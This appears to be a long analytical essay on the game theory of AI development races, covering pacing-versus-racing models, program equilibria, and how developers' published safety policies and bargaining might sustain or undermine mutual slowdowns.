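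Suppose one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. The leader paces while the follower races, and the follower catches up in 0.2 units of time. The leader's profits stay flat during that time because the gain from its own progress exactly offsets the loss from its rival's. Whether pacing was worthwhile depends on what the follower does next. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and its total is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the follower also begins to pace, the same formula gives the leader about 0.370.

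The leader loses 1.5% by slowing down if its rival is a committed racer, and gains about 7% if the rival reciprocates. A simple expected-value calculation, which goes beyond the paper's equilibrium analysis, suggests that the leader should try slowing down if it sees more than about a 17% chance of reciprocation. The leader loses little from a short trial because it can resume racing as soon as the trial fails. In the racing equilibrium, both firms keep racing because each is certain, correctly, that the other will not reciprocate.

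The paper doesn't specify a unit of time, and its rates look less strange when divided by ten and read as annual figures. At full speed, a firm's own progress then raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and the effective hazard is 9% a year. The cutoffs become 5% and 10%, which are high for an annual risk of disaster. Two firms that put the effective hazard at 3% would both choose to race, and would be right to do so given their own estimates and interests.

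### When a threat is enough

In the repeated game in the opening section, the rule was to pace until somebody races and then race for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that this strategy can sustain permanent pacing for a wide range of profit functions, provided that each firm gets at least as much from joint pacing as from joint racing at every level of capability it will pass through.

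The threat to race forever if a rival breaks away is credible only if a firm would want to carry it out, even though racing puts its own profits at risk. The proof assumes that the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)α, the growth that a firm loses by pacing alone, so racing is the best reply to a racer. The worked example falls outside the proof because its hazard rises without limit as the firms move away from the threshold, but pacing is an equilibrium there without any special punishment. When the danger is too great for any firm to carry out the threat, the threat is unnecessary because a leader already has enough reason to slow down.

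In Han and colleagues' races, copying a rival's last move did not improve safety because the response came too late. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, respond immediately and earn profits continuously, so each always has future income that its rival can threaten.

The agreement that is best for the firms is not always the safest. Both firms can earn more by taking turns running ahead of the threshold than by pacing, provided that a firm's own progress is profitable enough and the hazard above the threshold is constant and between the two cutoffs. Each firm accepts the danger during its rival's turn in return for a turn of its own. Successful cooperation between companies could in principle take this form, exposing the public to risk that simple pacing avoids.

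### Faster safety work and late starts

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace give up less growth when the threshold moves faster. A racing firm also gets less far ahead of the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous and so more tempting, but under the paper's assumptions the first effect is at least as strong.

In another of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the hazard rises about a quarter less steeply with distance. The effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.202, but the upper cutoff falls further, from 1 to 0.2. The hazard is now above the cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium, even though the technology is less dangerous at any given distance from the threshold. Patience also helps firms hold back, because the hazard is worst late in a race and a patient firm gives it more weight.

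Even when safety progress moves the threshold almost as fast as a racing firm advances, racing is still an equilibrium if the hazard rises slowly enough. In the model, safety progress is also automatic and uses no resources, whereas in Gan's model safety research uses computing power.

The outcome also depends on where the firms start. Two evenly matched firms that are already far above the threshold race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up a long period of growth while still living with the hazard. For the same reason, a firm with a lead may race forever when safety is far behind. Shared danger is therefore better at keeping firms near the threshold than at bringing them back to it. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that companies will restrain themselves once the danger becomes obvious.

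### How far two firms go before they stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask how far two firms like theirs would push the technology before stopping.

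Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The hazard comes from developing more advanced technology, so it ends when both have stopped, but profits from existing products continue.

The firms advance only up to a limit. A firm that assumes its rival will stay at its present level has an especially strong incentive to advance, because it expects to gain a lead. Even this firm stops when the hazard has risen to equal the proportional increase in profits from advancing a little further. Once the technology reaches that point, a firm whose rival has stopped will want to stop too. Each firm can therefore stop there knowing that the other will follow, so neither goes past it in any equilibrium.

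The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In this model, a rival's progress can only increase a firm's proportional gain from advancing, so the last firm still developing goes at least that far.

The two limits can be a long way apart. In one of the paper's examples, the value of a firm's product grows at a rate of 0.3, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop after 1.01 units of time. If the more capable firm gets a larger share, the limits in one case are about 1.91 and 3.47. Adding up the hazard along the way gives these probabilities of disaster:

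| | Time of the last stop | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Market always split equally | 1.01 | 22% |
| Contest for market share, lower limit | 1.91 | 44% |
| Contest for market share, upper limit | 3.47 | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for the contest, both firms go all the way to the upper limit. They hold back in the sense that they stop there, because continuing would be worse for them, but the chance that they reach it without a disaster is less than one in four. Shared danger therefore limits recklessness, but the limit is fairly loose when competition for customers is strong.

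This view also assumes that stopping removes the danger. Suppose instead that each advance adds a permanent hazard. Firms would then decide whether to stop based on how fast the hazard is rising, because they face its present level either way. A severe but steady hazard would not make them stop. A higher level of background danger would make them race for longer, because it leaves them less of a future to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, waiting removes the danger of existing models because safety eventually catches up. The case for restraint is much stronger if safety research can do that in reality.

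The assumption that firms stop permanently is also strong. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's six-week delay were both temporary. If firms can start again, the upper limit no longer applies, and threats to resume could support either a longer race or an earlier stop.

### A rival that may never stop

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, and that news of a stop reaches the other firm after a random delay. They set the hazard high enough that two firms that trusted each other completely would stop immediately.

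In their main numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm per unit of current profit. Racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.74. If news takes two units of time to arrive on average, their formulas give three zones of trust:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
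| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or may race forever |
| Above about 17% | Stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms are less likely to race forever |

In the lowest zone, two rational firms destroy each other because neither can tell that the other is rational. In the middle zone, a firm will stop when it expects a rational rival to stop too, but it will not stop first. In the highest zone, stopping first is worthwhile even against a rival that would otherwise race until it heard the news. Dividing the odds of rationality at this zone's lower edge by the actual odds, then squaring the result, gives an upper bound on the chance that two rational firms both race forever. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other is rational, the bound is about 4%.

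These boundaries are low because the danger is extreme. A firm that stops in vain loses only 0.44, since racing was nearly worthless anyway. Less dangerous technology requires more trust. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas give no middle zone, and every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each firm thinks there is at least a 38% chance that the other is rational.

### Whether the dilemma has the right payoffs

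Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by arguing about the payoffs directly. They argue against the view that a state, usually the United States, serves its own interests by racing to AGI. As they describe that view, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, and they change three of these numbers.

They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because they think haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including preventive war, deliberate misuse and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. This change produces the prisoner's dilemma in the first table of the opening section. Making AI systems do what developers intend would address only one of the dangers they list, a takeover by systems that pursue their own goals. Racing also weakens safety research. Much of that research tests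 whether a model is dangerous, and a warning is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models.

The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because a state might need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, and they could prevent such a gap by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. Very rapid self-improvement by AI might open the gap anyway, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

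Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks further. The game is now a stag hunt. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do so.

The last change matters most, because without it any doubt about the rival would still favour racing. It is also the easiest to dispute. The extra 2 comes partly from agreements that states can verify and enforce, so some of the appeal of cooperation depends on states having already worked out how to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more persuasively that the other side's choice is not fixed. A state that races may convince its opponent that restraint is impossible, and so create the race it feared. This is a real danger wherever racing and pacing are both equilibria.

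They take no position on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that a firm in that position should race unless the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff.

Only part of the argument carries over from states to companies. Companies do not threaten one another with missiles, but the doubt about winning still applies, because leads among the American companies are short and a competitor can sometimes narrow the gap by training on the leader's outputs.

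### More firms, and firms that disagree about the danger

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms, while the American frontier alone has at least six. Fudenberg and Koh say that their argument for the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms. If one firm stops at the limit, the others see it and face the same problem with one fewer competitor, and so on down to a last firm that also prefers to stop. Their theorem about pacing has no such extension, and trust becomes harder with more firms. A company with five rivals, each independently 90% likely to stop, can be only 59% sure that all of them will. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that companies in their model race even at a loss once there are too many of them, and list consolidation among the policies that can improve matters in some circumstances.

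A more serious difficulty is that the firms in both papers know exactly how dangerous the technology is. They agree on the hazard at every level of capability, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* they also agree on where the safety threshold is. Real companies have no exact measure of the danger and could easily disagree about it.

Suppose, in the worked example with its rates divided by ten, that one firm believes the effective hazard is 9% a year and the other believes it is 3%. The second firm's estimate is below the lower cutoff of 5%, so it prefers a race to pacing together. The first would pace with a willing partner, but its estimate is below the upper cutoff of 10%, so it races too once it knows that its rival will. To the worried firm, a rational but unworried rival looks just like the type that never stops. Better evidence about the danger could therefore encourage restraint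 as much as better relations between the companies could, provided that the evidence is alarming enough.

If both firms believe that the risk is low, this view offers little hope that they will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent racing is the only equilibrium outcome for firms that start level on the threshold if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough. This holds even if firms can make promises and threats based on everything that has happened so far. The discounting condition is demanding. With the α and β of the worked example, *r* would have to be above 4.5 instead of 3. Low risk alone therefore does not prove that every form of cooperation must fail.

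Firms may also judge their own risk correctly while the public has good reason to object. A firm whose profits grow fast enough can accept a 3% annual chance of losing everything, but it considers only the profits it could lose. The two economists point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the wider losses into account. Laws that made firms pay for those losses could have that effect. Without such laws, shared danger restrains firms only from disasters that would ruin them, so in these models they would have no reason to slow down to prevent a harm that fell mainly on other people and left the industry in business.

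## The view that developers can be modelled as agents that read each other's rules

In the models so far, a firm learns about its rival by watching its actions. In another branch of game theory, each player can read the other's decision rule before acting. Players can then cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, even if neither trusts the other or fears a disaster. The theory might apply to frontier developers because they publish safety policies, some of which state how the company would respond to its competitors.

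### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's text before choosing an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes his result and two later designs meant to repair its weaknesses.

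Tennenholtz's example is a program that paces if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise races. If A and B both submit this program, each gets 3 under the payoffs in the first table of the opening section. If A submits anything else, B's program races, and A gets at most 1. Mutual pacing is therefore stable. Racing was the better choice in the ordinary game because A could not affect B's action, but here A's choice of program does affect it.

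Two programs that always race are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimise its payoff (1 in this table). In one such equilibrium, B always paces and A races two thirds of the time, so A averages 3.67 and B averages 1, the same as B would get if both raced.

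The exact-copy program is also fragile. If B's programmer writes the same rule in slightly different words, the texts no longer match and both programs race.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a program that paces if it can prove that the other program will pace, and otherwise races. Two such programs can both pace even if their code differs. Each needs a proof about the other before it will pace, which seems to leave them stuck, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem makes the proofs possible. By this theorem, if you can prove that a claim would be true if it had a proof, then you can prove the claim itself.

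If the claim that both programs will pace had a proof, each program would find the proof and pace, so the claim would be true. Anyone can check this implication by reading the two programs, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Both programs therefore find it and pace.

The argument works, although it sounds circular. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines why, using the sentence "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Suppose the programs verified that sentence. They could also verify that they had done so, and together these would prove that both will pace. Each program was looking for that proof, so both would pace. This reasoning shows that the sentence is true, so the reasoning itself can serve as the verification.

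Proofs about how another program will behave are hard to find when that program is something like a large neural network, which nobody can fully interpret. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 design doesn't need such proofs. His program cooperates with a small probability, ε, regardless of what its opponent does. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, the simulated program may start a simulation of its own, and so on. With ε at 0.05, the chain averages 19 simulations before one program paces outright. The program simulating it then copies it, and so does each earlier program in the chain, so both players always pace. Because the program sometimes paces outright, an opponent that always races can exploit it slightly, averaging 1.15 instead of 1, but that opponent would get 3 by pacing.

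Oesterheld's design has trouble with three or more players. A program that simulates two opponents, each of which simulates two more, may never finish, because with ε at 0.05 each simulation starts 1.9 others on average. Simulating one opponent at random does not always help, because a simulation in which B races does not show whether B raced first or was punishing C for racing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers, which lets each one control how deep the simulations go. Companies could face a similar problem if two rivals speed up in the same month, because a third may not know which started it.

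### Institutions that read each other's bylaws

Critch and colleagues apply these ideas to human institutions as well as software, since a company can read another company's bylaws much as a program can read another program's code. Their programs have limited time, so they search only for proofs of up to *k* characters.

Their strict program races unless it finds a proof that its opponent will pace, while their lenient program paces unless it finds a proof that its opponent will race. Critch and his co-authors prove that, once *k* is large enough, two strict programs both pace and two lenient programs both race. This is surprising because the lenient program seems friendlier, since it never races against an opponent that paces.

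In the lenient pair, each program looks for a proof that the other will race, and if both searches fail, both programs pace. Such a proof can exist, even though it seems to require an endless chain in which each program has already found a proof about the other.

But if the claim that both programs will race had a proof of at most *k* characters, both programs would find the proof and race, which would make the claim true. Löb's theorem applies to claims like this, which would be true if they had a proof, and Critch had already proved a version of it for proofs of limited length. That version shows that a short enough proof exists when *k* is large, so both programs find it and race.

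Two strict programs also pace, by the same argument. When the researchers described the strict pair to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would race.

A lenient program's behaviour depends on how long a proof it can read. If it can read only ten characters, it cannot prove anything, so it paces even against an opponent that always races. If it can read a billion, it finds the proof that its opponent will race, and races too. Two lenient institutions might likewise cooperate only because they do not understand each other well, and closer inspection could lead them into conflict. Critch and his co-authors therefore advise institutions to switch from lenient rules to strict ones before revealing their inner workings.

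Another of their programs is closer to what AI companies have offered. It paces if it can prove that its opponent will pace if it does. Two of these programs will also pace when they face each other, even though they resemble two people who each say "I'll do it if you will" and wait for the other to start. The reason is the same as before. The claim that both will pace would be true if it could be proved, and it follows that it can be proved.

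The paper sketches how institutions might copy this. Each inspects the other's policies, culture and staff, and both sign what the paper calls a cooperative affidavit, a document predicting that they will cooperate. If each already has a rule to cooperate once it is sure the other will, the prediction reassures both and so comes true, without either having to enforce anything. The idea was still a conjecture when the paper was written, because nobody had found a proof of Löb's theorem that follows the same steps as the affidavit.

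The results do not require certainty, which institutions can rarely have about each other. In one version, each program looks for a proof that the other will pace with at least 90% probability. If it finds one, it paces with 90% probability. The two programs then pace together at least 80% of the time.

Critch and colleagues also respond to the objection that mutual transparency is unrealistic. They argue that players can reach a Nash equilibrium in a one-off game only if each somehow knows what the other will do. If companies understand each other that well, they could use the same openness to reveal commitments and get a better result than mutual racing. This is a fair argument against treating ordinary game theory as more realistic, but knowing a rival's plans does not give a company a way to make a binding commitment of its own.

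### The rules that developers have published

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" provided that its frontier rivals verifiably did the same. This leaves much unspecified for a competitor trying to read it as a rule. The word "expect" makes it a forecast, but a program would need an instruction. "Slow down or temporarily pause" covers everything from a short delay to a complete stop.

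The pledge also depends on developers already having systems to verify that others around the world have stopped or slowed, and to prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. Favaro and Clark want to help build such systems. They add that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they do not propose answers. They also think a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced companies in more than one country, so a single unwilling developer might be enough to release Anthropic from its pledge.

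Amodei's November essay makes the pledge harder to interpret, because he rejected pausing but supported slowing down. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The essay is consistent with the pledge if Anthropic mainly means the "slow down" half, but a competitor deciding whether to halt its own training would have to guess whether it does.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protection. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments did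 not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The theory gives some support to this change. In the first table, a rival has a reason to pace if the company paces only with a willing partner, but not if the company always paces. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem and hopes that its new commitments will help prevent a race to the bottom.

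These commitments are in an appendix to the policy. The first three rows below summarise them as of version 3.4, in effect since July 2026. The last row covers the case they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
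| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one cannot show that its models are safe | No specific commitment to delay |

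The last row describes a race, which companies will often be in when leads last only a few months. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, which leaves the decision open.

The second row resembles the strict program, since Anthropic promises to delay only when it has strong evidence about everyone else. But it promises to match its competitors' precautions, not their speed, so if they all became very safe without slowing down, Anthropic could meet its commitment without slowing down either.

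The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability if a competitor releases a system with the same kind of capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

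Suppose two companies have this clause and keep their safeguards at 10 on some scale. If a third company releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 2, the first two may lower theirs to any level above 2, as long as they judge the added risk to be small. One careless developer can therefore lead the others to weaken their safeguards. But companies that follow the clause cannot start a race to the bottom among themselves, because neither may cut its safeguards first.

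This is closer to the lenient program, because OpenAI keeps its safeguards up unless it confirms that a competitor has behaved badly. But the theorem about two lenient programs does not apply to OpenAI's clause. Those programs race because each predicts that the other will race, while the clause applies only to a release that has already happened. If a strict program met a lenient one, Critch and colleagues suspect that the strict one would race and the lenient one would pace, but they list the question as an open problem. Nobody could yet derive the outcome, even if both companies' policies were as exact as code.

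### Two matching pledges are not enough

Suppose that A and B each announce, "I will pause if you pause, and carry on if you carry on." If only one of them pauses, the other has broken its word. Both keep their word if they both pause, and also if they both carry on, because neither pledged to go first. Reading the pledges more carefully therefore will not show which of these two outcomes will happen.

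Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study rules of this kind using the example of two people who will each go on vacation only if the other does. Their model assumes that when several outcomes fit the players' rules and one is best for everyone, the players get that one. Under this assumption, our two companies would pause in both games from the opening section, since a joint pause gives each company 3 and a race gives each 1.

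The assumption makes sense if players hand their rules to a computer or a trusted third party, which then picks the outcome. Bastianello and Ismail say that players could do without a third party if they had a common understanding of how to settle such cases. But competing AI companies have no common understanding of when a pause begins.

The programs described above solve this problem with a step in their code. The "I'll do it if you will" program searches for a proof that the other program will pause, and pauses if it finds one. To imitate it, Anthropic would have to deduce from a competitor's published policy that the competitor will pause, and the competitor would have to deduce the same about Anthropic. Nobody can deduce that from a text in which a company only "expects" to pause, under conditions that its own executives will judge.

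Oesterheld's program relies on simulation, and a company cannot run a copy of its competitor's board. The company can guess what the board would do or have staff role-play its members, but cooperation does not pass back along a chain of guesses as it does along a chain of simulations.

Suppose each of two companies has a 5% chance of pausing outright and otherwise does whatever it sees the other do. If they were Oesterheld's programs, both would always pause. Real companies would both pause only if at least one went first, which has a probability of just under 10%. If each new generation of models gave them another chance, it would take seven generations for a joint pause to become more likely than not.

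So one company has to go first, or an outsider has to set a date for both. In the worked example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader lost only 1.5% by going first for a short time, and a company that believed this could reasonably try it. Otherwise, the companies would need an outsider they all trusted to announce that the conditions were met.

Adding companies makes conditional rules even less informative. Bastianello and Ismail show that with four or more players, every combination of actions can be an equilibrium if a failure to agree gives everyone the worst payoff in the game. At least six American companies are at the frontier, so a theory of this kind would be compatible with anything they did.

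### When a reader cannot rely on the text

Unlike a submitted program, a company's policy can change during the game. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so competitors may get no warning. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

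The move from unconditional to conditional promises in version 3.0 is the most important example. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called this a massive change because the earlier policy had clearly presented itself as unconditional. A competitor that had planned around the old text would have wrongly predicted what Anthropic would do in 2026.

A developer's power to amend its policy does less harm when changes are public and competitors can respond quickly. If developer A pauses because of developer B's policy and B then rewrites it, A can resume, having lost only the time in between. The harm is greater if a short delay could make A lose its place at the frontier permanently.

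Vague wording is a more serious obstacle, because a reader can't tell what a rule requires even when its text stays the same. The commitments in the first two rows of the table apply only when there are "highly capable" models. Anthropic's threshold for such models is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research. The company revised this threshold in July and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

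In November, informed readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to confidential company data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that progress appeared to have crossed it.

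In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not believe its newest released model had met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But a program that depended on whether the condition held would need a single answer.

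The conditions about competitors are even harder to apply. Anthropic has to judge whether it has a "significant lead" and whether other companies can make "strong arguments" about models they may not have released. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Even if a policy were complete and precise, checking whether the company was following it would be a separate problem.

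The most basic difference is that a program carries out its own rule, while a policy depends on people who can ignore it. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. Strictly defined, a conditional commitment is a binding promise to act in a certain way if others do, and none of the clauses above is binding in that sense.

Reputation may bind companies to some extent. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. Those companies, he says, then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, developers read and respond to each other's rules, although he is describing the success of his own strategy. His examples also concern practices that a company can adopt one at a time while continuing to compete. Even a company with good intentions would find it much harder to keep a pledge to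 stop training a model.

The importance of enforcement depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced pledge should change nothing, because each company does better by racing even if it trusts the other to pace itself. In the opening section's assurance game, pacing is a company's best choice if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pace itself too, so a pledge that raised its estimate from 40% to 60% would change its best choice without enforcement. Published policies can therefore help companies that already fear a shared disaster enough to want restraint, but for other companies the policies would need to be closer to binding, in the way that code determines what a program does.

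## Bargaining over who slows down, and by how much

In most of the games so far, every company had the same choice between pacing and racing, but a real agreement would also have to settle each company's terms. A company in front usually gives up more by slowing down than a company behind it, so it may want a shorter delay, a looser limit or something in return. Bargaining theory starts from what each party gets if the talks fail (the disagreement point), which for AI developers is what each would get from racing.

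### Dividing the gain

Suppose racing is worth 40 to a leader and 20 to a follower, measured in money, and a joint slowdown would be worth 100 in total. By slowing down together, the companies would gain 40 more than by racing, and they have to divide that gain.

John Nash, who also gave his name to the Nash equilibrium, proposed a solution in 1950. He listed four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet:

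- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Measuring one party's payoffs on a different scale, as when a thermometer switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the deal.
- If the parties would pick a certain deal from a long list, they still pick it after someone crosses other deals off the list.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. Under that rule, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

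In the example, the product of the gains is largest, at 400, when each company gains 20, so the leader gets 60 and the follower 40. A split of 70 and 30 would give a product of only 300. If the slowdown itself brings each company 50, the follower pays the leader 10 to reach the settlement. This is a side payment, money or another benefit that one party gives another to make a deal acceptable.

The leader gets more only because it would do better in a race. Every extra 10 that a company could earn by racing raises its share of the settlement by 5, so even a company that fully expects to sign can gain by preparing to race. If the leader spends 4 on chips and this raises its racing value by 10, it gains 1 overall, although the chips add nothing to the 100 being divided. So a company that spends heavily just before negotiations may still sincerely want an agreement.

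Suppose that side payments are impossible and the only available deal gives each company 50. The leader accepts if racing is worth 40 to it but refuses if racing is worth 55, even though the slowdown would still be worth 25 more than the race to the two companies combined. If the follower could pay the leader, any amount between 5 and 30 would leave both better off than racing, and Nash's rule would set the payment at 17.5. Competition law may prohibit such a payment, since even a mutual commitment to pause can resemble an agreement to restrict output (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

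Companies that cannot pay each other might still find a deal both will accept. The political scientist James Fearon, in a study of why states fight costly wars, notes that parties to a dispute can usually link it to other issues, take turns or leave the choice to chance. Suppose another deal, in which the follower does most of the slowing, is worth 80 to the leader and 10 to the follower. The follower would reject it, just as the leader rejects the deal worth 50 to each. But a coin toss between the two deals is worth an average of 65 to the leader and 30 to the follower, and both prefer that to racing. However, whichever company loses the toss would then rather race than keep its word.

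Nash's rule always picks a deal when one exists that both parties prefer to the race, so it cannot explain why talks fail. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, raises a similar objection to theories of war. Because war is costly, he argues, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer, so a theory must explain what stops them from reaching it, not just why war looks attractive to a state. A theory of an AI race must do the same. Fearon also doubts that two states would stay stuck in an assurance game, since they could solve a pure coordination problem by talking. If he is right, and if companies are like states in this respect, companies that prefer mutual restraint but still race must face some further obstacle. Fearon identifies two that could stop even rational parties. They may hide what they know, or they may be unable to commit to the deal.

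### When neither side can prove what racing is worth

Suppose the follower can add a payment to the deal that gives each company 50. The leader's racing value is either 40 or 55, and only the leader knows which. A payment of 5 would satisfy the leader in both cases and leave the follower with 45. If the follower offers nothing, it keeps 50 when the leader's value is 40, but gets only its own racing value of 20 when the leader's value is 55. Offering nothing therefore has the higher expected value for the follower if it thinks the lower value is more than five-sixths likely. If the leader's value turns out to be 55, the companies race even though a deal could have left both better off.

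The leader cannot prevent this by announcing its racing value, because it would claim 55 whether its true value was high or low. Failure also becomes more likely as the payment needed to satisfy a strong leader rises. If the higher value were 70, the follower would have to pay 20 to be sure of a deal, and it would gamble whenever it thought the lower value was more than one-third likely.

A mediator could solve the problem in this example by fixing the payment at 5, but no such remedy works in general. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object, when it is uncertain whether any price would suit both. If both must take part willingly and nobody outside adds money, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever one would be worthwhile.

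AI developers probably face that kind of uncertainty. A company that thinks the danger is small may prefer racing to any slowdown, and its rivals cannot easily tell whether it really prefers this or is holding out for better terms. The theorem allows for a government to help by subsidising the deal.

Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders knew their army was stronger than Russia supposed, but Russia had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A developer with a powerful unreleased model is in a similar position, because the evidence that would convince a rival might also help it catch up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to states, notes that satellite images can reveal a data centre's capacity but not which algorithms run there. It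 predicts that capabilities will become harder to judge as developers keep their best models internal for longer.

States sometimes fight to prove strength they cannot demonstrate any other way. Similarly, a developer might release a model partly to show its competitors how well it would do in a race. Some of what looks like racing could then be an expensive form of negotiation, although it would be hard to distinguish from actual racing.

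### Power that shifts after signing

The other obstacle arises when one company will grow stronger after signing and cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. This can stop a deal even if both companies know everything about each other.

Suppose a slowdown would last ten years and be worth 100 a year to the leader and the follower combined, while a race begun now would be worth 40 a year to the leader and 20 a year to the follower. The agreement limits the training of new models but lets the leader use its existing AI to improve its research methods. After one year, those methods have improved so much that a race would be worth 90 a year to the leader and nothing to the follower. The leader can then credibly threaten to leave, and under Nash's rule the new terms give the leader 95 a year and the follower 5.

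The follower can foresee this, so it expects 45 from the last nine years of the agreement. Racing at once would give it 200, so it would need 155 in the first year to make signing worthwhile. The slowdown produces only 100 that year. If the leader can give it no more than that, the follower races, even though ten years of slowdown would have been worth 1,000 in total and the race is worth 600.

In Fearon's theory, this is how preventive wars begin. The declining side fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Likewise, the agreement here can fail because the follower knows what terms it will face in a year. The follower may not suspect the leader of planning to cheat or race, and both may have good intentions and understand each other perfectly.

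Companies have some remedies that states lack. The leader expects 855 from the last nine years, so it could borrow against that income and pay the follower 155 at the start, if the law allowed it. American companies are also subject to courts, unlike Fearon's states. A judge could in principle hold the leader to its original terms, but only if the contract was lawful and the other party was within the court's jurisdiction.

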